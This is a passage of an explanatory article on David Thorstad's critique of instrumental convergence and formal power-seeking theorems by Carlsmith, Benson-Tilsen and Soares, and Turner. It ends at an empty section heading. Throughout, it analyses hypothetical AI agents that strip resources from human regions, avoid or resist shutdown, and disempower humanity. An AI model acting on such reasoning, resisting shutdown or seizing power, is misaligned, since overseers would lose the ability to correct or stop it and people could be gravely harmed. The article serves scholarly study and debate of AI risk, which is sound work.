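# David Thorstad's critique of instrumental convergence and the power-seeking theorems

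## The argument from power-seeking and the claim Thorstad says it needs

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same few means, such as resources, survival and power, serve many different final goals, which are things an agent wants for their own sake. For example, money and another ten years of life would help both a person who wants to cure a disease and a person who wants to win an election. Since the late 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence have used this observation to predict how very capable AI systems would behave, even when nobody knows what those systems will want. If power helps with almost any goal, an AI agent with almost any goal has some reason to acquire it. The argument from power-seeking adds that advanced AI agents will probably seek power over humans, and that this could end in existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

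David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who writes the blog Reflective Altruism, thinks that defenders of this argument have established much less than it requires. Thorstad shares much of the moral theory of effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of the people worried about AI are effective altruists, and Thorstad disagrees with them mostly about how large the risk from AI is and what would show it.

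The critique began in 2023 on the blog, in a series called "Exaggerating the risks" that had until then dealt with climate change. Parts 6 to 8 discussed a long report on AI by Joe Carlsmith, for which Thorstad had been a reviewer. Part 7 covered instrumental convergence, and Part 8, the wrap-up, appeared on 3 June 2023. A later series on the blog deals with power-seeking. In November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published Thorstad's working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a reworked version of the argument, followed in June 2026.

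### Carlsmith's six premises

Both papers take the argument from Carlsmith, who first set it out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The report concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that give real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power would affect those objectives. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". The premises are below, with Thorstad's labels and the probability Carlsmith gave each in 2021, assuming the earlier ones hold.

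1. Possibility: by 2070 it will be possible, and affordable, to build APS systems (65%).
2. Incentives: people will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, once in use, than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Power-Seeking: some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, doing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them (65%).
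5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will scale, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: this loss of power will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, the six figures come to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

This version is harder to dismiss than many earlier ones because it drops several of their assumptions. Carlsmith does not assume that AI abilities will leap ahead overnight or that one machine will dominate the world, and tries to avoid treating AI systems as maximisers of a utility function. The argument also does not require every system to go wrong. On this account, the failures are frightening because the failed system keeps working against its makers. In a 2022 talk, Carlsmith compared this with a nuclear meltdown, where contamination spreads and is hard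 to clean up but is not trying to spread. A capable agent with a bad objective would be trying, possibly with more skill than the people working to stop it.

Defenders use instrumental convergence to support two premises, Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking. According to Thorstad, they support Power-Seeking by arguing that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and Alignment Difficulty by arguing that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. Some critics attack other premises, doubting that anyone will build such systems by 2070 or that every kind of disempowerment would be catastrophic. Thorstad mentions these objections but does not pursue them.

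Carlsmith states instrumental convergence more narrowly than most. His claim covers only misaligned systems, those whose objectives differ from what their designers intended, and among these only systems that plan strategically towards the faulty objective. He holds that we should expect such a system, by default, to seek power in unintended ways on at least some of the inputs it could meet. His report also gives an example of misalignment without power-seeking, in which an AI that runs an electrical grid sends electricity to town A during certain storms while cutting off town B. People may suffer badly, but the system poses no threat to the whole future because it has not tried to seize more computers to improve its plans or to stop anyone from switching it off. Carlsmith grants that a strategic planner might stay like this, and treats the link from misalignment to power-seeking as an empirical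 claim. In the same section, he identifies this link as one of the places where the report's abstractions are most likely to mislead.

### From useful means to catastrophic ones

Thorstad works from an older and broader statement of instrumental convergence, which comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom first argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. He then uses instrumental convergence to predict something about such a machine despite this range of possible goals. Certain "instrumental values", among them self-preservation and keeping one's present goals, would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom concludes that "these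 instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The sentence leading up to this definition makes a stronger claim, about "almost any" agent rather than "many".

Thorstad's central move is to split this thesis into two claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that several values would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such values. Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it. Many later writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, then assume or briefly argue that Goal Pursuit follows. Thorstad credits the distinction to the 2023 wrap-up post and to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who has written on the same thesis.

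The example of money shows why the inference can fail. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank tomorrow, even if certain to get away with it. The money would still be useful, but Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization is about individual goals, while Goal Pursuit is about agents, who generally have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one.

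Suppose that some quantity of power would raise an agent's chance of achieving a goal by *p*, that the agent values the goal at *V*, and that getting the power would make it lose *C* in terms of everything else it values. Goal Realization requires only that *p* be greater than zero for many goals. But the agent will pursue the power only if *pV* exceeds *C*, which *p* alone cannot settle. (This assumes the agent weighs expected gains and losses. Thorstad notes that AI systems may not fit such a model, but does not rest the critique on this point.) Christian Tarsney (2025) reaches a related conclusion by a different route in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but concludes that it may be of limited use for prediction because we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

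Even Goal Pursuit doesn't settle how far an agent will go. Most people pursue money to some extent, but far fewer would rob a bank for it. Almost nobody seeks total and permanent control over humanity, partly because the attempt would fail, but also because most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing in itself. Thorstad therefore formulates a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain values to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad says the argument from power-seeking needs this claim to reach Disempowerment and Catastrophe, and a claim this strong needs a correspondingly strong argument.

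Bostrom's text supports the point about degree. He writes that agents with no intrinsic interest in survival would still care about it instrumentally "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions. A modest degree would satisfy that claim but would not lead a machine to fight humanity for control of the planet.

The bank robbery example is weaker against Carlsmith, who considers the objection that humans do not seem especially power-seeking. Carlsmith answers that people refrain partly because of their circumstances. Their abilities are close to those of their peers, the law restrains them, and for most of them founding a billion-dollar company would not be worth the effort. Yet most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Humans seek power when it is easy to get, and a very capable AI system might find a good deal of power easy to get.

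That answer establishes Goal Pursuit for easy gains, but picking up the cheque, as described, hurts nobody. Thorstad stipulates that the robber escapes the law, which leaves only conscience as a deterrent, and Carlsmith also counts ethical constraints among the things that hold people back. Thorstad and Carlsmith differ mainly in the agents they have in mind. Thorstad imagines an agent with decent values and a use for money, whereas Carlsmith's thesis is about agents whose objectives have already gone wrong. Carlsmith remarks that good objectives can themselves settle which ways of seeking power are acceptable. For a misaligned agent, *C* might be small, but it might also be large, since a system can be wrong about which town should get electricity and still put great weight on not harming people. We can't tell from the robbery or the cheque which kind of misaligned agent to expect.

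### Must the claim hold for a wide range of agents?

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about "a wide range" of agents, whereas Carlsmith's Power-Seeking premise is only about "some" systems, a word Thorstad keeps in his restatement. A defender of the six premises can therefore logically reject Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and keep the conclusion. The argument may succeed even if nine in ten designs would never try to seize control.

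The difference can be large. Suppose that companies deploy 200 separately designed systems, and that each has a 1% chance of being the kind that would go to catastrophic lengths. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one system is of that kind is about 87%, even though such behaviour would not be typical. If all 200 are instead copies of one model with the same goals, the chances are not independent, and the probability falls to about 1%. A system that tries to take over must also succeed against humans and the other 199 systems, which is part of why Carlsmith gave Disempowerment only a 40% probability even after granting the premises before it.

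Carlsmith's wording is also weaker than Thorstad's in that disempowerment happens "in aggregate". Many systems might each take a moderate amount of power, without any of them aiming at world domination, and together leave humans with very little. One can read Catastrophic Goal Pursuit to cover this case by asking what would follow if all the agents succeeded together. But the comparison with a would-be world ruler then no longer fits, because humans who would never seek global power do compete for land or market share.

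Instrumental convergence was attractive because it promised a prediction without detailed knowledge of an AI system's goals. If power appeals strongly enough to nearly every possible agent, it hardly matters which agents people build. If the claim is only that power appeals this strongly to some agents, it matters a great deal, and the defender has to explain which features of the designs or the training would produce the dangerous ones, and how often. How common power-seeking is also matters to Alignment Difficulty, a claim about how hard it is to avoid power-seeking systems. Such systems would be easy to avoid if they made up a tiny and recognisable fraction of the useful designs.

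Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, as Thorstad words it, is stronger than Carlsmith's conclusion requires. A fairer version would be that enough of the misaligned planning systems people are likely to deploy would seek enough power, alone or together, to disempower humanity. This is still much stronger than Goal Realization, and Thorstad's objection that it can't be inferred from the usefulness of power still applies.

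### Five challenges, and then three

In the 2024 paper, Thorstad considers whether mathematics can supply the missing support. Several researchers have proved power-seeking theorems, which are offered as formal backing for the claim that AI agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad raises five challenges to these theorems.

- Premise shifting: the theorems most directly support some claim other than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, for instance that agents tend to keep their options open.
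- The wise fool problem: theorists credit an agent with the wits to overpower humanity, yet model its mind with tools too simple even for human thought.
- Designer neutrality: the proofs assume next to nothing about the people who will design the systems, and so reveal little about what those people's choices will lead to.
- Threat durability: some of the dangers in the models have easy technical fixes.
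- Amorality: many of the results concern agents with little moral understanding or motivation, which leaves open how better agents would behave.

The premise-shifting objection is about what follows from the mathematics. The other four objections are mostly about whether the models resemble the AI systems that people will build, and a reader can accept every proof and still raise them.

Thorstad aimed the 2024 challenges at two bodies of work: a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent strips resources from parts of the universe it does not care about, and a set of 2021 theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues on the value of keeping options open. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad drops the 2015 model, which is now covered in a longer version available on request, and replies instead to an informal argument that AI systems will seek catastrophic amounts of power because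 their goals will be misaligned. Thorstad now raises three challenges to the work of Turner and colleagues. Premise shifting and threat durability remain from 2024. The third, "motivational inertness", is new and holds that we learn little about what an agent will do from what it would do if someone reshuffled the values it places on different outcomes. It reuses some older material, including a version of the example of a person deciding whether to help an old lady or mug her, which illustrated amorality in 2024.

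Thorstad holds that because governments are interested in existential risk from AI, the argument for that risk needs to be correspondingly strong. He also holds that doubts about the argument from power-seeking weaken the case for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

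## A model of agents that take resources from regions they do not value

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued informally that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would have incentives to protect themselves and amass resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares 2016) gave this argument mathematical form. (Thorstad dates the paper to 2015, when it circulated.) One reply to Omohundro's argument was that the universe has so many resources that powerful machines would leave humans alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore imagine an agent that does not care what happens where humans live, and ask whether it would still have a reason to interfere there.

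### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each of which is in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region and distributes a pool of resources among the regions. Some actions require resources, and some produce new ones. Resources include technology as well as energy and matter. The agent's actions in one region affect the others only through the shared pool.

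The agent assigns a utility to each possible state of each region and adds these up across regions. It works out in advance where every strategy leads, then follows the feasible one that ends with the highest total. The model includes humans only as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that gives back all the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. The formal definition is stricter than this example because every step has to return the resources put into it. They prove three theorems.

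1. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, meaning that all its states have the same utility. If a cheap lunch there is compatible with an optimal strategy, then some optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
2. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and resources from a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
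3. The same is true of an agent that does care about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose inside the region.

Theorem 3 can be written as an inequality. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without taking anything from this one, and let *v* be what it can get from them with the proceeds of a cheap lunch here. Let *c* be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of this region. Every optimal strategy takes resources from the region if

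*v* − *u* > *c*.

The proof is that an agent that takes the resources loses at most *c* inside the region and gains *v* − *u* outside it, so any strategy that takes nothing does worse.

In the original paper, the value of a whole history is the value of its final state, so *c* bounds what the agent can lose in that one state. Such an agent would be willing to ruin a region for a thousand steps if it could restore it for the last one. Thorstad restates the model with utility added up over all time steps but still defines *c* by comparing two single states, which leaves the bound unclear. Over ten steps, an agent with a *c* of 10 could lose up to 100 inside the region, so a total gain of 30 elsewhere would not guarantee that it takes anything. To bound the total loss in this version, one would have to multiply *c* by the number of steps. Thorstad's objections do not depend on which version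 is used.

The conclusion of all three theorems is also weaker than it may sound, because an agent "takes resources" if it performs at least one action in the region that yields new resources. Putting up a single solar panel in a desert would qualify. How much the agent takes depends on the details of the case.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares supply such details in a toy example, the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means the bit has been used up. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and each region has a weight that sets how much a 1 there is worth.

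Suppose the human region holds ten 1s and another region holds ten 0s. In Thorstad's restatement, the agent can burn only 1s. If a 1 is worth 1 in the human region and 3 in the other, the starting position is worth 10. The agent can burn all ten human bits to turn the other region's ten 0s into 1s, which are worth 30, so it burns them all. If we swap the weights, the starting position is worth 30 and each transfer would lose 3 and gain 1, so the agent leaves the human bits alone.

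Under the original rules, the agent can also burn 0s, so it depends less on the humans. With the first set of weights, it could burn five of the 0s in the other region and turn the remaining five into 1s, for a total of 25 with the human region intact. Burning the human bits still gives a higher total, 30, but the margin is now 5 instead of 20. The inequality leads to the same conclusion, because *c* is 10, the difference between ten 1s and none, while the energy from the human region raises the value of the other region from 15 to 30. Under these rules, the agent will burn the human bits only if a 1 elsewhere is worth more than twice as much as a 1 in the human region.

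### The case for reading it as a warning

If the human region has a weight of zero, such margins no longer matter. As long as the other regions together start with at least as many 0s as one region has bits, every optimal strategy burns all the human bits or all but one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this to answer the claim that a powerful AI would ignore us because there is so much more energy elsewhere. An agent that wants as much as possible can use both the asteroids and the Earth, even though the asteroid belt may well be a better place for solar panels. Anyone who claims that it would spare the Earth has to show that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible, since a square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, another hundred million or so in plants and other biomass.

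This argument requires that the agent can act in all regions at once, so that work on Earth never delays work in the asteroid belt. A real system might have to choose where to begin, but it would presumably begin on Earth, where its makers built it, so this limitation is only slightly reassuring.

Other critics had suggested that intelligent machines would cooperate with humans because trade is useful for almost any goal. In the model, an agent that is indifferent to the human region trades only while trade gains it more resources than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the incentive to trade could protect humans from a machine not much stronger than humanity as a whole, but they do not expect it to restrain a much stronger one.

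They do not conclude that powerful AI must be dangerous. Designers could avoid building systems that maximise a utility function, or could choose one that gives the agent the right incentives for the region where humans live. They also acknowledge that the model is simple, that real systems cannot find the best strategy in a whole universe, and that the theorems are mathematically easy.

### Indifference and familiar tradeoffs

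Thorstad accepts the results about indifferent agents but does not find them informative. Nobody needs a theorem to predict that Thorstad, who cares little for the welfare of coffee beans, will grind them every morning. The argument from power-seeking is supposed to cover a wide range of agents, including those that care about humans, so it cannot assume that agents are indifferent to humans.

Thorstad reads the remaining result, Theorem 3, as a point about tradeoffs. Moving resources from one region to another is often harmless and sometimes right, as when a government taxes a rich province to build hospitals in a poor one. An argument from Theorem 3 to existential catastrophe therefore needs a further claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Tradeoff Likelihood. This is the claim that any superintelligent agent is likely to face an option that would take resources from the human region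 for the benefit of other regions, take enough to disempower humanity permanently, and seem to the agent better than refraining. If the agent also always does what it judges best, such a catastrophe is likely.

The theorem describes what follows if the gain exceeds *c*, but it gives no reason to expect this when the agent would be giving up humanity's whole future. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad names two ways an agent's values could be bad enough for the gain to exceed *c*. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent assigns much less disvalue to human disempowerment than it should, which in this model means that *c* is too small. In "rapid swamping", the agent values some other goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the disvalue of disempowerment, which means that *v* − *u* is very large.

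The Bit Universe makes swamping look harder than it might be, because a bit taken from the human region never yields more than one bit elsewhere. The general model has no such limit. Suppose that a 1 is worth 3 in the human region and 1 everywhere else, and that only the human region contains the material for a spacecraft, which would take the whole region to build. The spacecraft would give the agent access to a hundred more regions of ten 0s each. By burning half the bits in each and setting the rest to 1, the agent would gain 500, while losing 30 in the human region. A 1 in the human region would have to be worth more than 50 to prevent this. Whether such trades are possible in the real universe is a factual question that the theorem does not settle.

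Thorstad also argues that moral philosophers have discussed such tradeoffs for decades. Robert Nozick's "utility monster", for example, benefits so much more from resources than anyone else that maximising total welfare would mean giving it everything. Philosophers have proposed many ways to resist such conclusions, and an agent clever enough to overpower humanity should be clever enough to use them. If Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent's mind is too simple for that, they face the wise fool problem.

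The proposals do not all work equally well inside the model:

- Side-constraints, which forbid certain acts whatever their benefits, work best. They remove strategies from the agent's menu before it looks for the best one, so the size of the gain stops mattering. They do need to cover the right acts.
- Bounded utility helps only if the bound is in the right place. Utility in the Bit Universe is already bounded, since there are finitely many bits, and the agent burns the human region anyway. But if the other region could never be worth more than 15, the agent could reach that limit by burning five of its 0s, and it would spare the humans.
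- Extra concern for worse-off regions may only soften the result. Suppose that each region is worth its weight times the square root of its number of 1s. With weights of 1 and 3 and Thorstad's rules, the agent stops burning when the humans have one bit left out of ten.
- Risk aversion changes nothing here because the model contains no risk. In a less predictable world, it might deter an agent from a gamble on seizing power, though leaving humans in charge could also look risky to the agent.

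So Thorstad is right that an agent could resist catastrophic tradeoffs and that the theorems do not rule out such agents. But philosophers devised these proposals to describe how agents ought to choose, so it doesn't follow that the systems people build will resist such tradeoffs.

### Does a high weight protect humans?

Thorstad objects that a designer, presumably human, has to set the weights. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to think that designers would give the human region a low weight, and Thorstad says that raising it would be "a simple matter". Resources would then flow into the human region from regions with lower weights, which is not obviously bad for us.

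Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not appear to have published a reply to Thorstad, and neither does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that supported their work. But their paper contains part of an answer. They write that the agent "does not leave region *h* alone", *h* being where the humans live, whatever weight that region has. The agent burns the region's bits for energy if the weight is low, and turns as many of them as it can into 1s if the weight is high.

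In the worked example, the agent with the higher weight left the human bits untouched because they were all 1s, which is what the agent wants. Suppose instead that the people in the region care about a pattern of alternating 1s and 0s. An agent that values a 1 there at 3, and a 1 elsewhere at 1, will burn five bits from the other region and use the energy to turn the five human 0s into 1s. This destroys the pattern, and raising the weight to 3,000 would only make the agent willing to give up more of the rest of the universe to do it.

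An agent can therefore give the region a high weight without valuing what humans value. The weight determines how much the region matters to the agent compared with other places, and the utility function for the region determines what the agent wants to find there. Designers would have to get both right, but Thorstad describes only setting the weight as a simple matter.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also predict that the agent will have the wrong goals, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad objects that the theorems do not support this prediction and that the paper does not argue for it in enough detail. The objection is fair, because independence is a surprising assumption about a machine that people design to serve them. How reliably training gives AI systems the intended goals is a separate and disputed question.

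An agent might also be safe without wanting everything that humans want. The general model, unlike the Bit Universe, allows any utility function over the states of a region, including one that ranks every state in which humans remain in control highest. Carlsmith (2025) defends a related view in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He argues, against a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AI systems with quite alien motivations could still follow instructions safely when it matters.

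Thorstad suggests something similar when he asks why simple fixes would not work. The agent could estimate the probability that humans would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by that probability or by its square. If the probability is 0.1, an act worth 30 falls to 3 or less, and the agent prefers a harmless alternative worth 10. An act worth 10,000 would still be worth 1,000 if multiplied by the probability and 100 if multiplied by its square, so the agent would choose it either way. Thorstad also suggests that the agent could ignore every act for which this probability is below some threshold. That would exclude even the act worth 10,000, as long as the agent predicts human judgement accurately.

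## Turner's theorems on keeping options open, and whether they predict behaviour

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumed that resources are useful to the agent. Alexander Turner, a computer scientist then at Oregon State University, wanted to explain without this assumption why so many goals seem to call for the same behaviour. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019, final version 2021) study an agent that moves between abstract states, and ask which moves are best for most of the goals it could have. Thorstad concentrates on this work because most later power-seeking theorems build on it.

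### Power as average success

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, a standard model of choice over time. Such a process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. In Pac-Man, for example, a state is everything on the screen and the actions are moves through the maze.

A reward function *R* assigns a number to each state, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An agent that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on receives a total of

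*R*(*s*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂) + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, each step of delay halves the value of a reward, and if γ is close to 1, the agent is very patient. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted reward, written *V\**(*s*, γ) for an agent starting in state *s*.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

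POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V\**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

E is an average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution that represents the range of goals. For each reward function, *V\** is the discounted total reward the agent could get from *s* if it acted perfectly. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The fraction in front converts the discounted total into an average per step. An agent that gets reward *r* at every later step has a total of γ*r*/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives back *r*.

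Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can instead move to either of two states and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two numbers. With three such states it is 3/4. The definition doesn't refer to other agents, so an agent alone in its universe could have a lot of power.

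### What holds for "most" rewards

These figures depend on the distribution. If only the shutdown state ever had a reward, that state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function, or any distribution over reward functions, and permute the rewards among the states in every possible way. They say that *x* is at least as great as *y* for "most" rewards if, for every starting function or distribution, at least as many permutations make *x* greater than *y* as make *y* greater than *x*.

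In the 2026 paper, Thorstad writes the relation between the two counts as a strict inequality, but correctly describes it in words as "at least as many". The strict inequality fails if, for example, every state has the same reward, because reshuffling the rewards then changes nothing and both counts are zero.

Thorstad discusses two of the theorems, both of which compare an agent's options. An option records how often the agent would visit each state under some policy, with later visits discounted. State A's options contain a copy of state B's if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option at B into an option at A.

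- **States with more options have more power.** If the options at *s* contain a copy of the options at *s*′, then *s* has at least as much power as *s*′ for most rewards, at any discount rate.
- **Preserving options tends to be optimal.** Suppose two actions lead to parts of the environment that the agent cannot reach by any other action. If the options after the first action contain a copy of those after the second, the first is at least as likely to be optimal for most rewards, again at any discount rate.

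Moving to the more powerful state is not always better. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with power 2/3. With random rewards, going north is optimal only a third of the time, because for most goals it is a detour.

### A patient agent and an off switch

The application to shutdown is easiest to see with an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. Suppose it can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor that leads to two rooms, in either of which it can stay forever. The three final states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, in some order. Shutdown gets the 10 in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the agent does best to enter the corridor.

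With a hundred rooms, shutdown would be best in only one of every 101 permutations. This result depends on the agent's patience. An agent that looked only one step ahead would compare shutdown with the corridor, and each would have the higher reward equally often.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that patient optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. They add that such agents would generally stop their designers from switching them off if they physically could.

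### Dreamland

Thorstad answers with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move between freely but can never leave. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has four states, and the agent can also stay in any of them, there are now six final states and 720 ways to assign them six different rewards. In 480 of these, or two-thirds, the best state is in Dreamland. By the reasoning that led to shutdown avoidance, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland.

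Turner and colleagues could accept this conclusion, but then the threat has an easy technical fix. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathizes with the second answer, but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If four dream states deserve no more weight than one shutdown state, we can't infer much from shutdown being only one state.

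Turner has replied to a similar objection, that the theorems depend on an arbitrary choice of model because what we draw as one state might really be a million states that look alike to us. In the blog post *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner reports having once believed this but now rejects it, because the agent's implementation and its task's dynamics determine the right model. For example, if we added to each state a log of every command the agent had issued, including commands issued after shutdown, then shutdown would leave as many possible futures as staying on. On Turner's view, being able to write this model down does not justify using it.

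This is a good reply to someone who only redescribes shutdown as many states, but Thorstad proposes to build Dreamland, which would change the environment itself. A defender could object that Dreamland would need an enormous number of states to compete with the real world, though even twenty bits of memory have more than a million.

A better reply is that an agent that wants paperclips will assign zero value to every state in which it counts sheep, however many there are, and will avoid Dreamland for the same reason that it avoids shutdown. Dreamland therefore does not show that the threat is easy to fix. But this reply depends on the content of the agent's goal, so the example still shows that the number of states was never a good reason to believe in the threat.

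### Staying on and taking over

Thorstad objects that even if most agents would avoid shutdown, that would not show they would try to disempower humans. An agent might resist being switched off because it wants to go on saving whales. Shutdown avoidance would help explain why humans could not stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but the argument first needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents would seek power to that extent.

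Turner and colleagues extrapolate beyond their theorems and conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". But they write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others, and that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They and Thorstad therefore agree on the limits of what the theorems prove.

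Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. The first is that the agent might take resources from humans so that humans cannot use them to restrict its options. But Gallow argues that disempowering humans could also remove options, and an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the agent seeks power by definition. But power in this sense is only a good position from which to pursue one's goals, and those goals might include helping humanity.

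A defender could try to build the conflict with humans into the model. Suppose there are ten two-position switches, and humans control three of them and will not move them, so the agent can bring about only 128 of the 1,024 possible arrangements. If the agent could seize those three switches without losing any reward, and each arrangement had a different reward, it would have to seize at least one to reach the best arrangement in seven-eighths of the permutations of the rewards. This fits Tarsney's finding that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. But the agent's rewards in this example cannot depend on who controls the switches, because the states record only the switches' positions. If the states also recorded who was in control, an agent could assign a very low reward to taking control from humans.

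### Other values than the agent's own

The remaining objection, motivational inertness, is the most general, since an agent acts on its own values, not reshuffled ones. In the example of the old lady, Thorstad values helping her across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If these values were swapped, Thorstad would rob her. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping her is the best act in only 6 of the 24 permutations of the values. With a hundred possible crimes, the proportion would fall to 1 in 101, but thinking of more crimes does not make a person more likely to commit one.

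The permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with any of them. Turner's model does not include learning, so it cannot show whether the agent could have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they warn that this may be hard.

Tarsney gives a clearer reason to treat permutations alike, namely that this expresses ignorance about an agent's final goals. Someone who knew nothing about what an agent wanted would have no reason to think one outcome more likely than another to be its favourite. This is a sensible starting point, but designers know a good deal about how they train a system and how it has behaved so far. Tarsney also notes that the theorems assume that rewards add up over time, so they do not cover every kind of goal.

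Two later papers discuss more fully how an agent might come to have one set of values rather than another. Thorstad lists both as building on the original theorems, but he argues in detail only against those theorems.

### Retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli 2022) drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It covers any procedure that makes decisions according to some parameters, such as a utility function or the rewards used in training. Such a procedure is retargetable if changing the parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

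In their simplest example, Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. A procedure is *n*-retargetable away from death if every setting that favours death has *n* permutations that favour fruit instead. These permutations must be allowed settings, and they must all be different, even when they come from different original settings. At least *n* times as many settings therefore favour fruit as favour death.

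For an agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility, *n* is 2, which gives the same count as the off-switch example. A device that always chooses death is not retargetable, but a device that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1 is retargetable, although it maximises nothing. The result therefore covers many agents that do not maximise reward, which partly answers Thorstad's 2024 complaint that the theorems model powerful minds as simple reward-maximisers.

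To connect this with learning, Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards for the items can't send it elsewhere. A better algorithm might be able to fetch either a key in the first room or a sword a few rooms away. If it stays for the key because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards will send it out for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

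The theorem shows that *if* a training process is retargetable towards outcomes that require power, most settings in each set of permutations will favour such outcomes, but it does not show that real AI systems are trained by such a process. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that highly capable agents will pursue internal goals, and that different rewards in training would give them different goals, but they label this as speculation. They also say that the results are not concerning, or do not apply, if the AI is aligned with human interests or if its decisions are not retargetable.

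Retargetability also makes a system useful, because it lets designers direct the system to the tasks they want done. Suppose that 99 settings lead to power-seeking for every one that does not. Designers who chose a setting at random would get a safe one 1% of the time, but designers with a good method for finding safe settings might get one 90% of the time, even with the same ratio. To predict behaviour from the theorem, we need to know how reliable such methods are.

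### Goals that fit the training

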